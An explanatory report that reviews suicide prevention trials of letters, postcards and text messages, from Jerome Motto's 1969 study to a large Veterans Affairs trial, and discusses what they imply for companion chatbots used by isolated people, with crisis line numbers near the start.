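# What suicide prevention trials imply for companion chatbots serving isolated users

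## Suicide risk, isolation and companion chatbots: the background

About 49,000 people died by suicide in the United States in 2023, according to *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, an October 2026 study. Most research on suicide prevention concerns treatment, such as psychotherapy or medication. For more than fifty years, researchers have also studied low-intensity contact, which is brief, cheap and repeated but is not treatment. Examples include letters, text messages and short phone calls. Researchers test it partly because many people at risk turn treatment down or never get any.

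Companion chatbots, the conversational AI systems that some people use for a continuing personal relationship, also supply contact. In the earliest of the trials, which the psychiatrist Jerome Motto began in San Francisco in 1969, patients who had refused further care got about two dozen short letters over five years. A person sent the letters whether or not the patient had asked for them (sender-initiated contact). A chatbot sends automated replies within seconds at any hour, but usually only when the user opens it (on-demand contact). The trials are therefore not direct evidence of whether chatbots help or harm. They can show which features of human contact helped, did nothing or did harm, and we can then ask whether chatbot contact shares those features.

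Anyone having thoughts of suicide, or worried about someone who is, can call or text 988 in the United States, call Samaritans on 116 123 in the UK and Ireland, or contact a local crisis line or emergency number elsewhere.

### Thoughts, self-harm, attempts and deaths

Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life, ranging from a passing wish to a plan. A suicide attempt is a non-fatal, self-inflicted act with some intent to die. Self-harm includes any intentional self-injury or self-poisoning, regardless of intent to die. Many hospital trials count self-harm rather than attempts because hospital records document the injury or poisoning but often not the patient's intent. Death by suicide is the most important of these outcomes and by far the rarest.

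How rare suicide is depends on the group. *Assessment of the relationship between living alone and suicidal behaviors* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes a Swedish study of 21,096 patients with depressive disorders, of whom 5.8% attempted suicide and 0.7% died by it over five years. Even among people this ill, attempts were about eight times as common as deaths. Researchers can therefore detect a change in attempts much sooner than a change in deaths, which makes it tempting to use attempts as a proxy for deaths.

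Estimating suicide deaths from self-harm admissions can mislead, as a large British study shows. In *Living alone, loneliness and lack of emotional support as predictors of suicide*, Shaw, Cullen and colleagues (2021) followed half a million volunteers in UK Biobank, a health research project, for about nine years. Men and women had nearly the same rate of first hospital admission for self-harm, around 40 per 100,000 a year, but men died by suicide at two and a half times the rate of women (8.9 against 3.5 per 100,000 a year).

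An intervention can also change one outcome without changing another. Messages that make people more willing to go to hospital could raise the count of hospital-treated self-harm while making them safer. A conversation that eases suicidal thoughts for an evening may have no effect on whether the person is alive a year later. If a trial finds that an intervention reduces suicidal thoughts, separate evidence is therefore needed to show that it reduces attempts or deaths.

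### Reading a trial

Suppose (this example is invented) that 200 people leave hospital after harming themselves. All of them get usual care, meaning whatever follow-up they would have had anyway: an outpatient appointment, a call from a family doctor, sometimes nothing. A computer picks 100 of them at random to get letters as well. Because chance alone decides who gets the letters, the groups should be roughly alike in everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. A later difference between them then comes either from the letters or from luck. After a year the counts look like this:

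| | Letters and usual care | Usual care alone |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 100 | 100 |
| People with at least one episode of self-harm | 18 | 20 |
| Episodes of self-harm in total | 27 | 54 |

The proportion of people with at least one episode hardly differs between the groups (18% against 20%), but the event rate, which is the number of episodes in the group, is half as high with letters. This is because three people in the usual-care group came back ten times each and account for 30 of its 54 episodes. Without those three people, the letters group has slightly more episodes. The letters may help people who harm themselves repeatedly, or chance may have put three such people in one group, and a reader can't tell which from the event rate alone.

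Trial reports often give an odds ratio. The odds are the number of people with the outcome divided by the number without it, here 18/82 and 20/80, and dividing the first by the second gives 0.88. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and anything below 1 favours the letters. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 0.43 to 1.78, so the letters might cut the odds by more than half or raise them by about three quarters. "No significant difference" in a trial like this one means that the trial was too small to tell whether letters make a difference, and doesn't show that they do nothing.

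The problem is much worse for deaths. At the rate for men in UK Biobank, 200 people would average one suicide about every 56 years. Patients just out of hospital are at far higher risk, but even at fifty times that rate, the two groups together would have about one death a year.

### Isolation, loneliness and feeling like a burden

Isolated people have few or no close human ties, though they may not mind, while lonely people feel a lack of contact and may live with others. Most of what researchers know about isolation and loneliness as risk factors comes from cohort studies, which follow people over time without assigning them to an intervention. The usual measure is a hazard ratio, which compares how fast an event occurs in two groups. As with odds ratios, 1 means no difference.

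Luo and colleagues pooled nine cohorts totalling 3.7 million people. People who lived alone had a hazard ratio of 1.45 for suicide attempts (confidence interval 1.13 to 1.77) and 1.27 for death by suicide (1.06 to 1.48). The link between living alone and death by suicide was clear in men but almost absent in women.

Shaw and colleagues were able to separate living alone from loneliness, since the UK Biobank volunteers had also answered the question "Do you often feel lonely?" These are their hazard ratios after adjustment for age, income-related measures, health and each other:

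| | Death by suicide | Hospital admission for self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Men living alone (against living with a partner) | 2.02 (1.40 to 2.93) | 1.06 (0.83 to 1.34) |
| Men often lonely (against not) | 1.39 (0.97 to 1.99) | 1.74 (1.40 to 2.16) |
| Women living alone (against living with a partner) | 1.25 (0.72 to 2.15) | 1.04 (0.85 to 1.28) |
| Women often lonely (against not) | 0.92 (0.54 to 1.57) | 1.89 (1.57 to 2.28) |

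Men who lived alone died by suicide at twice the rate of men who lived with a partner, but they did not go to hospital for self-harm more often. Loneliness was associated with considerably more self-harm in both sexes. It was also associated with somewhat more suicides among men, although the confidence interval just includes 1, and with no visible increase among women. Only 85 women in the study died by suicide, so the intervals for women's suicide risk are too wide to rule out much.

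The adjustment lowered the hazard ratio for suicide among lonely men from 3.20 to 1.39. Part of that drop comes from allowing for past depression, which is right if depression made these men lonely. But if loneliness brought on the depression, the adjustment removes some of the harm that loneliness did. A single questionnaire at the start of the study cannot show which came first. The volunteers also do not represent Britain very well, since only 5.5% of the people invited took part.

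Studies that measure loneliness and suicidal thoughts at a single point tend to find a stronger link than studies that follow people over time. Among 17,084 older adults in *Associations between loneliness severity and depression and suicidal ideation among older adults*, 10.6% of the loneliest quarter reported suicidal ideation, compared with 3.5% of the whole sample. *Loneliness as an Interface Between Alzheimer's Disease and Suicidal Behaviour*, a meta-analysis from April 2026, gives an odds ratio of 2.54 for loneliness and suicide attempts across 43 studies of all designs, but 1.47 (1.00 to 2.16) in the three that followed people over time. Among people who already have depression or anxiety, loneliness does not reliably predict later suicidal ideation. Of six studies in the October 2026 review *Longitudinal associations between loneliness and outcomes of Common Mental Disorders (CMDs)*,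 two found that link and three found no significant one. Loneliness looks like a real but modest marker of risk, and it is a poor way to identify who is in danger.

The best-known account of why social ties should matter is the interpersonal theory of suicide, which the psychologist Thomas Joiner proposed in 2005. It centres on two states of mind. Thwarted belongingness is the sense of being cut off from other people. Perceived burdensomeness is the belief that others would be better off without oneself, which those others seldom share. Joiner argued that the desire to die is strongest when both are present and seem permanent, and that acting on it takes a further capability that most people who feel it lack. That would help to explain why suicidal thoughts are so much more common than attempts. The theory has less support than its fame suggests. Shaw and colleagues noted in 2021 that there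 was little empirical research on the belongingness part, and the evidence on burdensomeness consists largely of associations with suicidal thoughts.

Burdensomeness also comes up when people explain why they confide in chatbots. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 American adults who had recent mental health problems and had used AI for emotional support. The most common reason for turning to AI was not wanting to burden or worry another person (62.4%). Fewer said that they had no one they trusted to talk to (40.1%) or that professional help cost too much (30.7%). Most (71.3%) were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both. Everyone in the sample already used AI for emotional support, so the survey cannot show how common the motive is among people with suicidal thoughts generally. But many respondents had people they could talk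 to and used AI to avoid burdening them, so people who confide in chatbots do not always lack someone to call.

If Joiner is right that feeling like a burden contributes to suicidal desire, chatbots have both an advantage and a limitation. A person who fears being a burden can tell a chatbot anything without burdening anyone, and may say things they would otherwise keep to themselves. But the fear may remain after the conversation, because nobody has shown that they were willing to be bothered. An unrequested letter from another person is at least some evidence that someone is willing.

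### What a companion chatbot is, and who uses one

JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from the Virginia legislature's commission on technology and science, defines a companion chatbot as one that a company designs and markets for emotional support or social interaction, such as Replika or Character.AI. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are designed for tasks, though people confide in them too. The commission's staff argue that this distinction is not useful for policy, because the risks come from the underlying language model and from design features such as flattery and prolonging conversations, which a product can have whatever its maker calls it. This argument is persuasive, so this report uses "companion chatbot" more broadly to mean any conversational AI designed for, or widely used for, a continuing personal relationship, including a general assistant that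 someone talks to every night about their life.

The best figures on chatbot use in the United States come from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half used chatbots, about a quarter used them daily, and 44% used ChatGPT. Far fewer used them for anything personal. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* gives 10% for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* puts these figures at 20% and 7% for adults under 30, but only 2% and 1% for those aged 65 and over. Researchers have studied isolation most closely in people who, for the most part, do not yet confide in chatbots. The UK Biobank volunteers were between 37 and 73 when they joined, which makes the findings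 harder to apply to chatbot users.

In *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, 35.2% of 1,805 American adults under 50 said they used AI for mental health support at least weekly. That is hard to reconcile with Pew's finding that 10% ever use it for emotional support. The 35.2% figure comes from a commercial online panel and a different question. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* (2026) reports that 19.2% of American adolescents and young adults have asked a chatbot for mental health advice, close to Pew's figure for the under-30s.

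Although ChatGPT is always available, its maker, OpenAI, said in October 2026 that teenagers use it for under 15 minutes a day on average and that fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours straight (Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, 2026). A low average can still include a small group of very heavy users, and isolated people could well be over-represented among them.

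### How many users disclose suicidal thoughts

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.15% of the people using ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. This figure is widely quoted, and nothing better seems to have replaced it. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* used it in August 2026 to calculate that about 1.35 million people a week have such conversations, if ChatGPT has 900 million users. Varadarajan and colleagues were still citing it in November.

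The estimate is uncertain, and OpenAI warned that it might change materially as methods improve. This is partly because false positives can inflate a rate this low. If 150 of 100,000 users really express suicidal plans, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest will flag 135 people correctly and about 100 by mistake. The raw count would then give a rate of 0.235%, more than 50% above the true rate of 0.15%. Missed cases lower the count, and so does the definition, which excludes users who say only that they wish they would not wake up, because they express no explicit plan or intent.

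Estimates of how often people discuss mental health with chatbots can vary greatly with the definition used. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) classified 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations under two definitions. They found that 0.21% involved a real person explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem, while 4.90% contained some mental health content.

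OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. This matches the suicide figure by coincidence. The two groups overlap to some extent, but the company did not say by how much. The size of the overlap would be the most useful number for this report, because it would count people who are both at risk and attached to the chatbot they confide in.

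Nobody knows what share of people with suicidal thoughts tell a chatbot about them. In *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts*, a study of 58 people, Heo, McBride and colleagues (2026) described even the share who intend to do so as unknown. The people around a user often don't know either. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, 63.3% of the young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told no one that they had.

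## Jerome Motto's letters to patients who refused care

Jerome Motto traced the idea for his trial to letters he received as a young army officer during the Second World War. A woman he had gone out with about half a dozen times kept writing to him about the weather and her day, whether or not he answered. In HuffPost, the journalist Jason Cherkis quotes Motto as saying the letters meant so much because "anyone writing so consistently must be sincerely interested". Two decades later, as a psychiatrist in San Francisco, Motto wondered whether similar letters could help people who had been in hospital in a suicidal crisis and wanted no further psychiatric care.

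Motto published his first results in 1976, and the full account appeared 25 years later as Motto and Bostrom (2001), *A randomized controlled trial of postcrisis suicide prevention*. It contains three hypotheses: that long-term contact from professionals can prevent suicide among people at risk, that it works by making them feel connected, and that it matters most for high-risk people who refuse to stay in the health care system. The trial could test only the first. Motto's team randomised nobody who was still in treatment, so the trial could not show whether letters matter more to people who refuse it. The outcome was death by suicide, which is not a measure of how connected people felt.

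### The patients and the letters

Between 1969 and 1974, Motto's team interviewed 3,005 people hospitalised in San Francisco's psychiatric facilities for a depressive or suicidal state. Motto made his researchers memorise the 39-page questionnaire so that the interview would feel like a conversation, and one researcher spent many hours over several days with a single patient. Thirty days after discharge, the staff contacted the patients to ask about follow-up treatment and found that 843 (28%) had declined it or dropped out. The team then randomly assigned 389 of them to receive letters and 454 to receive no further contact.

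Both groups had been through the interview, so the trial compares getting letters from someone the patient had already talked to with hearing nothing more from that person. It can't show what a letter from a stranger would do. It also leaves out the first month after discharge. HuffPost reports that in the study's first year and a half, 16 patients died by suicide before the team could randomise them.

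Motto's team sent letters monthly for four months, then every two months for eight months, then every three months for four years, for a total of 24 letters over five years. The first letter was two sentences long. In it, the staff wrote "we hope things are going well for you" and said they would be glad to get a note if the patient wished to send one.

Each letter came from the staff member who had interviewed the patient, and the wording varied from one to the next, but these were still form letters that secretaries typed from templates. One template said that a regular letter "may seem a bit routine" but repeated that the staff remained interested. Patients wrote replies that were far from routine, and the staff answered them.

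Motto's strictest rule was to ask nothing of the patient. He ruled out suggesting a return to therapy, or asking patients to fill in a depression scale so that the researchers could check on their progress. Each letter came with a self-addressed envelope, but he insisted on leaving it unstamped because he thought some patients would feel obliged not to waste the stamp. Later researchers have copied the rule of asking for nothing more faithfully than any other part of his method. They now use the term "caring contacts" for short, scheduled expressions of concern that require nothing of the recipient.

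About a quarter of the recipients wrote back warmly, and 11 people (3%) asked for the letters to stop. Some replied with only a line saying they were fine, which Motto called a "kiss-off", but the staff kept writing to them. One man who had sent such a line sent five typed pages 18 months later. Like Motto during the war, he took persistence as a sign of sincerity. He called his correspondent the most persistent person he had ever met, "so you must really be sincere in your interest in me".

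### Deaths in the two groups

In these main results, survival means the estimated share of patients who had not died by suicide. The two rows marked "about" are not in the paper but can be calculated from its other figures.

| | Letters | No further contact |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 389 | 454 |
| Survival at two years | 0.983 | 0.964 |
| Suicides in years one and two | about 7 | about 16 |
| Suicides in years three to five | about 8 | about 5 |
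| Suicides in all five years | 15 (3.9%) | 21 (4.6%) |

Over the first two years, patients without letters died by suicide at about twice the rate of those who got them (one-tailed p = 0.043). Over the full five years, the difference was not significant. The five-year counts give an odds ratio of 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 1.63), so letters could have cut the odds of suicide by more than half or raised them by about 60%.

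Motto and Bostrom also report a lower suicide rate in the letters group "in all five years of the study", which can only be true of the cumulative rate. That rate was lower in the letters group after two years and still slightly lower after five, but between those two points the letters group had, if anything, more suicides than the other group. By year 14 the two rates were the same.

### How strong the two-year result is

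Motto's trial is known as the first to reduce deaths by suicide, a reputation that depends on about 23 deaths. If one more person in the letters group had died in the first two years, the one-tailed p-value would have risen from 0.043 to about 0.07. A trial would need about 1,100 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large with the usual two-tailed test, and Motto's had around 400. Significant results from trials this small tend to overestimate the effect, because only a large difference can reach significance.

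The p-value also depends on the test being one-tailed. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if letters had no effect. A one-tailed test counts only differences in the direction the researchers hoped for, while a two-tailed test also counts equally large differences in the other direction, which doubles the p-value to about 0.086. A one-tailed test is reasonable if nobody would take seriously a finding that letters did harm, but Motto himself left the stamp off the envelope because he feared that even a stamp could put pressure on a fragile person.

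The choice of a two-year window is also a concern. The researchers checked each participant against the state's death records about once a year, so they could have compared the groups after one, two, three, four or five years. Each extra comparison raises the probability of getting a p-value under 0.05 by chance. Looking early makes sense because risk is highest soon after discharge, when the letters were also most frequent, but that would justify a one-year window just as well. The 2001 paper does not independently confirm the 1976 one. According to HuffPost, the 1976 paper already reported the difference between the groups at two years, and the 2001 paper follows the same patients for longer.

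The most technical doubt is about the randomisation. Random assignment makes two groups alike only if researchers count everyone in the group they were assigned to, including people the intervention never reached. The letters group appears to have included only patients whom the staff had contacted. If so, anyone whose letters came back unopened would have been dropped from that group, while similar patients stayed in the group that was sent no letters. People who can't be traced may well be less settled and at higher risk, so leaving them out would make the letters look more effective than they are.

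The group sizes fit this suspicion. If the team had tossed a fair coin for each of the 843 patients, a gap at least as wide as 389 to 454 would occur only about one time in forty. The team may have had another reason for unequal groups, and the paper gives few details of how the team assigned patients. But if 65 untraceable patients are missing from the letters group, and they died by suicide at the same rate as patients without letters, including them would raise the one-tailed p-value to about 0.07. It would rise further if their risk was higher than average.

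*Rethinking Suicide Prevention Research* (Griffin, Hassler and colleagues, 2025) argues that the field relies too heavily on strict cut-offs for significance and may be discarding useful findings as a result. On that view, it matters little whether the trial's p-value is just above or just below 0.05. The best estimate is that letters prevented about 1.9 suicides per 100 patients in two years, and the data are compatible with anything from about 4 fewer suicides per 100 to a fraction of one more. If the best estimate is right, preventing one death took about 630 letters to 53 patients. Few psychiatric treatments are as cheap, so a hospital could reasonably send letters on evidence this weak.

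Treating the trial as proof is harder to justify, and later trials have not settled the question. Skopp, Smolenski and colleagues, in *Caring contacts for suicide prevention*, pooled six trials with 6,218 participants and found that the results for suicide deaths after one year were consistent with either an increase or a decrease.

### Whether the effect faded with the letters

Motto and Bostrom concluded that the letters' protective effect weakened as they came less often and disappeared some time after they stopped. One of the trial's best-known lessons is that contact has to continue to keep protecting people.

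The timing fits that conclusion only loosely. The letters dropped from eight a year to four after the first year, then stayed at four a year through the fifth. Yet the gap between the groups was still 1.9 percentage points at two years, a year after the change, and it shrank to 0.8 by the fifth year. Perhaps four letters a year are too few to matter, or people stop noticing letters that keep coming. Patients also move, and the researchers often could not tell whether a letter had arrived.

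The letters may also have postponed some deaths. For the two groups' running totals of deaths to meet, the group with fewer early deaths must have more later. A delay of several years would still matter a great deal, particularly to people whose crisis might pass in that time. But the same pattern would appear if the letters had no effect and the group that received them was lucky for the first two years, then had ordinary ones.

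A proper test of whether protection ends when contact ends would randomise people a second time, perhaps after two years, so that some kept getting letters and others did not. Motto's patients who were sent letters all got them on the same schedule. The idea is plausible, and anyone who plans to withdraw contact from people at risk should take it seriously, but it comes from the shape of a curve based on 36 deaths.

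### Connectedness, or a way back into care

Motto believed the letters worked because they made people feel less alone. He and Bostrom wrote of being "joined to something meaningful outside oneself" as a source of emotional stability. The warm replies give this some support, but they came from about a quarter of the recipients, and a person can enjoy a letter without being less likely to die by suicide. The trial did not measure connectedness in either group, so it can't show whether people who felt more connected were more likely to survive.

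Other replies suggest a different explanation, that the letters gave patients a way to get help. HuffPost describes a patient who wanted help finding a home for a cat, and a young man who asked for a letter to the Army about his time in hospital. In 1973 a woman wrote to ask for a phone call at any hour because she thought she was having a nervous breakdown. Retro Report interviewed several of Motto's colleagues for *suicide veterans and how a simple idea tried to combat a crisis*, which recounts that the team got some patients into treatment after they wrote back. People who had refused care, and relatives who saw the letters, now had the address of someone who knew the patient's history and would answer. The group that received no letters had no similar contact, so some of the difference in deaths may come from the help that people received after writing back.

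*Mechanisms of brief contact interventions in clinical populations* (Milner, Spittal and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 20 papers on letters, postcards, phone calls and crisis cards. Nine papers credited social support, and eight credited what the reviewers call suicide prevention literacy, which includes knowing what help exists and how to get it. Some papers named both. The reviewers judged these two the most likely mechanisms, but they warned that the trial researchers may have come up with their explanations after seeing their results.

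*Caring Letters Sent by a Clinician or Peer to At-Risk Veterans* provides some more direct evidence that letters lead people back to care. American veterans who got letters were more likely to use the veterans' health service afterwards than a similar group from earlier years. The comparison was not randomised, and the pandemic fell between the two periods.

Both explanations can be true of the same person. James Wooley, a veteran who took part in a later study that used emails, told Retro Report about a message he received around the holidays, when he was lonely in a new city. He said it made him feel better. It also reminded him that he had somewhere to go in a crisis and would not be burdening anyone by asking for help.

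Researchers could separate the two by sending some patients letters with no way to reply and others a plain reminder of where to get help, then counting both deaths and visits to services. If the benefit comes from connectedness, the letters should work even when patients cannot reply. Motto's letters always combined an expression of interest with an envelope addressed to a person who would write back, so his results cannot show whether either would have been enough alone. The Mental Elf's *Brief interventions after suicide attempts*, a 2026 commentary, still lists the mechanism as an open question.

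## Postcards, text messages and letters after Motto

Motto counted deaths among people who had refused further care. Most of the researchers who took up his idea recruited people whom a hospital had just treated for self-harm. They kept them all in usual care and sent messages that were cheaper than Motto's letters, for one year instead of five. They counted returns to hospital, which are common enough for a trial of several hundred people to have some chance of detecting a difference. The later trials therefore can't confirm or refute Motto's two-year result.

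### Eight postcards in Newcastle

The best known of these trials began in 1998 at a hospital in Newcastle, Australia, that treats nearly everyone in its region who comes to hospital after self-poisoning. *Postcards from the EDge project* (Carter, Clover and colleagues, 2005) describes how a handheld computer randomly assigned 772 patients before anyone asked for their consent. Staff then asked only the 378 people assigned to postcards whether they wanted them. The 76 who said no stayed in the postcard group for the analysis, which keeps the groups comparable but dilutes any effect. The rest were to be sent eight cards over a year, in sealed envelopes, for less than 15 Australian dollars a person.

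Carter, Clover and colleagues (2013), in *Postcards from the EDge*, followed the same patients for five years:

| | Postcards (378 people) | Usual care alone (394 people) |
|---|---|---|
| People readmitted for self-poisoning within one year | 57 (15.1%) | 68 (17.3%) |
| Readmissions within one year | 101 | 192 |
| People readmitted within five years | 94 (24.9%) | 107 (27.2%) |
| Readmissions within five years | 252 | 484 |
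| Suicides within five years | 5 | 6 |

The event rate in the postcard group was about half that in the usual-care group (rate ratio 0.54 at five years, confidence interval 0.37 to 0.81), but nearly as many people came back at least once. The postcard group also had fewer psychiatric hospital admissions (447, compared with 710 in the usual-care group), although slightly more people in the postcard group were admitted at least once.

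Almost all of the gap in self-poisoning between the two groups came from a few women. In the usual-care group, 25 women returned three or more times and accounted for 345 of the group's 484 readmissions, an average of 14 each. The postcard group had 16 such women, with 119 readmissions. Everyone else came back about equally often in both groups (133 readmissions with postcards, 139 without).

The cards may have helped the people who return most often. That surprised Carter and colleagues, who had expected them to be the least likely to respond to something so simple. But random assignment may, by chance, have put more of the most frequent repeaters in the usual-care group, and some details of the results make this hard to dismiss.

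The gap in readmissions between the two groups did not fade after the postcards stopped. Between the second and fifth years, the postcard group had 151 readmissions and the usual-care group had 292, about the same ratio as in the first year. Carter and colleagues suggest that patients had learned other ways of responding to a crisis. But the same steady gap would also appear if the postcard group had contained fewer patients prone to repeated readmission from the start.

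The people who refused the cards had 46 readmissions over five years, or 0.6 each, compared with 1.2 each in the usual-care group. The cards can't explain this difference, because these people never received them. They may have refused because they were already doing better, but their low rate still contributes to the apparent benefit of the postcards.

The usual-care group also had a higher proportion of women than the postcard group (74% against 62%), a difference that chance would produce in fewer than one trial in a thousand. Women returned more often than men. If both groups had the same proportion of women, the effect would be only slightly weaker, with the rate ratio rising from 0.54 to about 0.6. The imbalance therefore does not explain the result, but it does raise some doubt about how alike the groups were in other ways.

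The evidence that postcards work only in women is weak. Many readers have concluded that men don't benefit because the five-year rate ratio was 0.55 for women and 1.11 for men, but the researchers decided to compare the sexes after seeing the main results. If cards worked equally well for everyone, a difference at least this large would still turn up about one time in ten.

### The same idea in Christchurch and Tehran

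A trial in Christchurch, New Zealand, shows how easily a few frequent attenders can distort a trial's results. The researchers copied the Newcastle cards, cut the number to six, and planned to recruit 700 people who had come to hospital after self-harm. Recruitment was difficult because clinical staff were reluctant to enrol patients. After eight months, the interim results showed 14 repeat visits to the psychiatric emergency service per 100 people sent postcards, against 33 per 100 people not sent them. The researchers considered this difference strong enough to stop recruiting at 327 people.

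They then checked everyone's hospital records. In the year before the trial, the postcard group had averaged 0.31 visits for self-harm and the usual-care group 0.61. Before adjustment for this difference, the rate ratio for all repeat visits was 0.73 (0.56 to 0.95), which looks like a replication of Newcastle. After adjustment, it was 1.07 (0.80 to 1.43). The adjusted share of people who returned was 26.6% with postcards and 27.2% without.

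Carter and colleagues call the Christchurch results equivocal, which is fair, since the trial ended with fewer than half the people it needed. But those results also bear on their own trial. They report that 17% of each Newcastle group had been in hospital for self-poisoning before, and that the median number of earlier admissions was zero in both. We can't tell from either figure whether one group contained a few more people with ten or twenty earlier admissions, and the result depends on those people.

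The Tehran trial is the strongest evidence in favour of postcards. In *Postcards in Persia*, Hassanian-Moghaddam, Sarjami and colleagues randomised 2,300 patients over the age of 12 who had been admitted to a hospital for self-poisoning between March and June 2006. The trial was three times the size of the Newcastle one, and half the patients were sent nine postcards over a year. National Elf Service's *Wish you were here. Postcards reduced suicide in non-Western self-poisoners* gives a rate ratio of 0.64 for suicide attempts (0.42 to 0.97). Despite that title, the finding concerns suicide attempts and ideation, not deaths.

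In Tehran, unlike in Newcastle, the share of people affected fell as well as the number of events. In the second year, after the cards had stopped, 31% fewer people in the postcard group attempted suicide (interval 6% to 50%), or about one fewer for every 35 people sent cards. A few people making repeated attempts could not account for that result. Suicidal ideation was also less common in both years, but this finding deserves less weight because researchers can learn about ideation only by asking, and people who have received nine kind cards from a hospital may be reluctant to tell it that they still feel suicidal. The cards had no visible effect on self-injury (rate ratio 1.03).

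It is unclear why postcards did more in Tehran than in Christchurch. The Christchurch researchers suggested that the effect may depend on how much support people already have. If so, a card adds most when people have little other support, like Motto's patients, who had refused everything else.

### Automated texts in Sydney

Text messages eliminate most of the cost of sending postcards, and no one has to post them. *Efficacy of a short message service brief contact intervention (SMS-SOS)* (Stevens, Sperandei and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that enrolled 804 people treated for self-harm at three Sydney hospitals. The 373 people in the text group got nine messages over a year. Each message used the person's name, expressed concern and gave the numbers of crisis services. A computer sent the messages on a fixed schedule, rotating three templates. Recipients knew that the messages were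 automated and that they could not reply.

After two years, repeat visits for self-harm were 22% less frequent in the text group (rate ratio 0.78, 0.66 to 0.91). As in Newcastle, a similar share of people came back in both groups (24.1% with texts, 25.3% without), and the time until their first return was also similar. All four people who died by suicide were in the usual-care group, which would happen about one time in twelve if texts made no difference.

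Stevens and colleagues reported a benefit of 123 fewer visits, but the difference was that large partly because the text group had 58 fewer people. Their rate ratio implies about 255 visits with texts and 378 without. In groups of equal size, the difference would be closer to 80.

The confidence interval is probably also too narrow, because it comes from a model that treats repeat visits by the same person as independent. In Newcastle, a model that allows for the clustering of visits within people gave an interval about two and a half times as wide as the simpler model would have. The same widening in Sydney would give an interval of roughly 0.5 to 1.2, which includes no effect. Stevens and colleagues tested for clustering, found that it fell just short of significance, and based their main result on the simpler model, with a model that allows for clustering as a check. Visits in Sydney may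 have been less concentrated in a few people than in Newcastle, but the 22% figure is still much less certain than the published interval suggests.

The groups were unequal because the Sydney team, unlike the Newcastle team, left out people who declined the texts. This could have biased the result in either direction. But the 88 people the Sydney team left out, for this or any other reason, were if anything less likely than the others to harm themselves again, so excluding them probably did not make the texts look better.

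Women in the text group again had fewer repeat visits (a rate ratio of 0.73) and men did not (1.06). As before, the researchers made this comparison after the fact, and the difference between the sexes was not statistically significant. Two trials with the same pattern are more suggestive than one, but a future trial should recruit enough men to test whether the effect differs by sex.

Of these trials, the Sydney one is the closest to contact from software. One of Motto's patients took persistence as proof of sincerity, but an automated text can't show that anyone persisted, and the Sydney patients knew their texts were automated. If the texts worked, then either people can benefit from a message they know no one typed, or the reminder of whom to call helped them. We can't infer much from either possibility about a chatbot that talks for hours, because the Sydney patients got less than one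 message a month, and the messages pointed them to other people.

### Texts and emails in the US military

American researchers tested texts on 658 soldiers and Marines who had reported suicidal ideation. Half got 11 messages over a year, starting the day after they enrolled and including one on their birthday. The early start matters because risk is highest just after a crisis. The first Newcastle card and the first Sydney text arrived only after a month, and Stevens and colleagues cite evidence that a third of repeat attempts happen within that first month.

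The two main outcomes, chosen in advance, were current suicidal ideation and incidents serious enough for hospitalisation or medical evacuation. The texts had no significant effect on either. However, the rate of attempted suicide, a secondary outcome, was 9.0% among those who got texts and 14.9% among those who did not (odds ratio 0.52, 0.29 to 0.92).

Halving the odds of an attempt would be a remarkable effect for 11 texts, and there are good reasons for caution. The researchers tested several outcomes, so one may look significant by chance. They had data on attempts for only 461 of the 658 people (70%). The result rests on 21 people who attempted suicide in one group and 34 in the other, and a simple comparison of those counts gives a p-value of about 0.05. A similar trial of caring emails to military personnel and veterans found no benefit for self-reported attempts or hospital admissions.

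### Letters to people who had called a crisis line

Every trial so far is too small to measure an effect on deaths and barely large enough to measure one on attempts. In June 2020, the US Department of Veterans Affairs began a larger programme, sending letters to veterans who had contacted its crisis line. It sent them to nearly everyone eligible, so it had no randomised group without letters.

*Caring Letters Sent by a Clinician or Peer to At-Risk Veterans* reports a trial that randomly assigned 102,709 veterans to receive nine cards signed by either a clinician or a fellow veteran whom they had never met. Every envelope also held a card listing the crisis line's number and other places to get help. Among the 94,310 people in the main analysis, 7.4% of those who were sent letters from a veteran attempted suicide within a year, compared with 7.6% of those who were sent letters from a clinician.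 Deaths from all causes and use of health care were also similar in the two groups.

The sample is large enough that the confidence interval rules out a difference in attempts of more than about half a percentage point. Before the programme began, researchers had tried to find out who should sign the letters. Suicide Prevention QUERI, a research programme within the department, summarises a survey in which veterans most often preferred letters from a mental health counsellor or a primary care doctor, and preferred post to emails or texts. When researchers later interviewed people who had received the crisis line's letters, many could not remember who had sent them, though they could describe how the letters had made them feel.

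The signature may have made no difference because the letters themselves did nothing, so the trial doesn't show that the sender's identity is unimportant. Both signatories were strangers, so the trial can't show the effect of a letter from someone the recipient knew, as in Motto's trial. Both were also human, so it doesn't support replacing them with a machine.

To find out whether the letters worked at all, the researchers compared recipients with people who had contacted the crisis line and got no letters, mostly because they had done so before the programme existed:

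| Within 12 months | Letters | No letters | Adjusted hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide attempt | 7.7% | 7.8% | 1.02 (0.95 to 1.09) |
| Death from any cause | 4.4% | 4.0% | 1.07 (0.96 to 1.18) |
| Outpatient mental health care | 70.9% | 75.1% | 1.19 (1.17 to 1.22) |
| Inpatient mental health care | 10.9% | 12.2% | 1.14 (1.07 to 1.21) |

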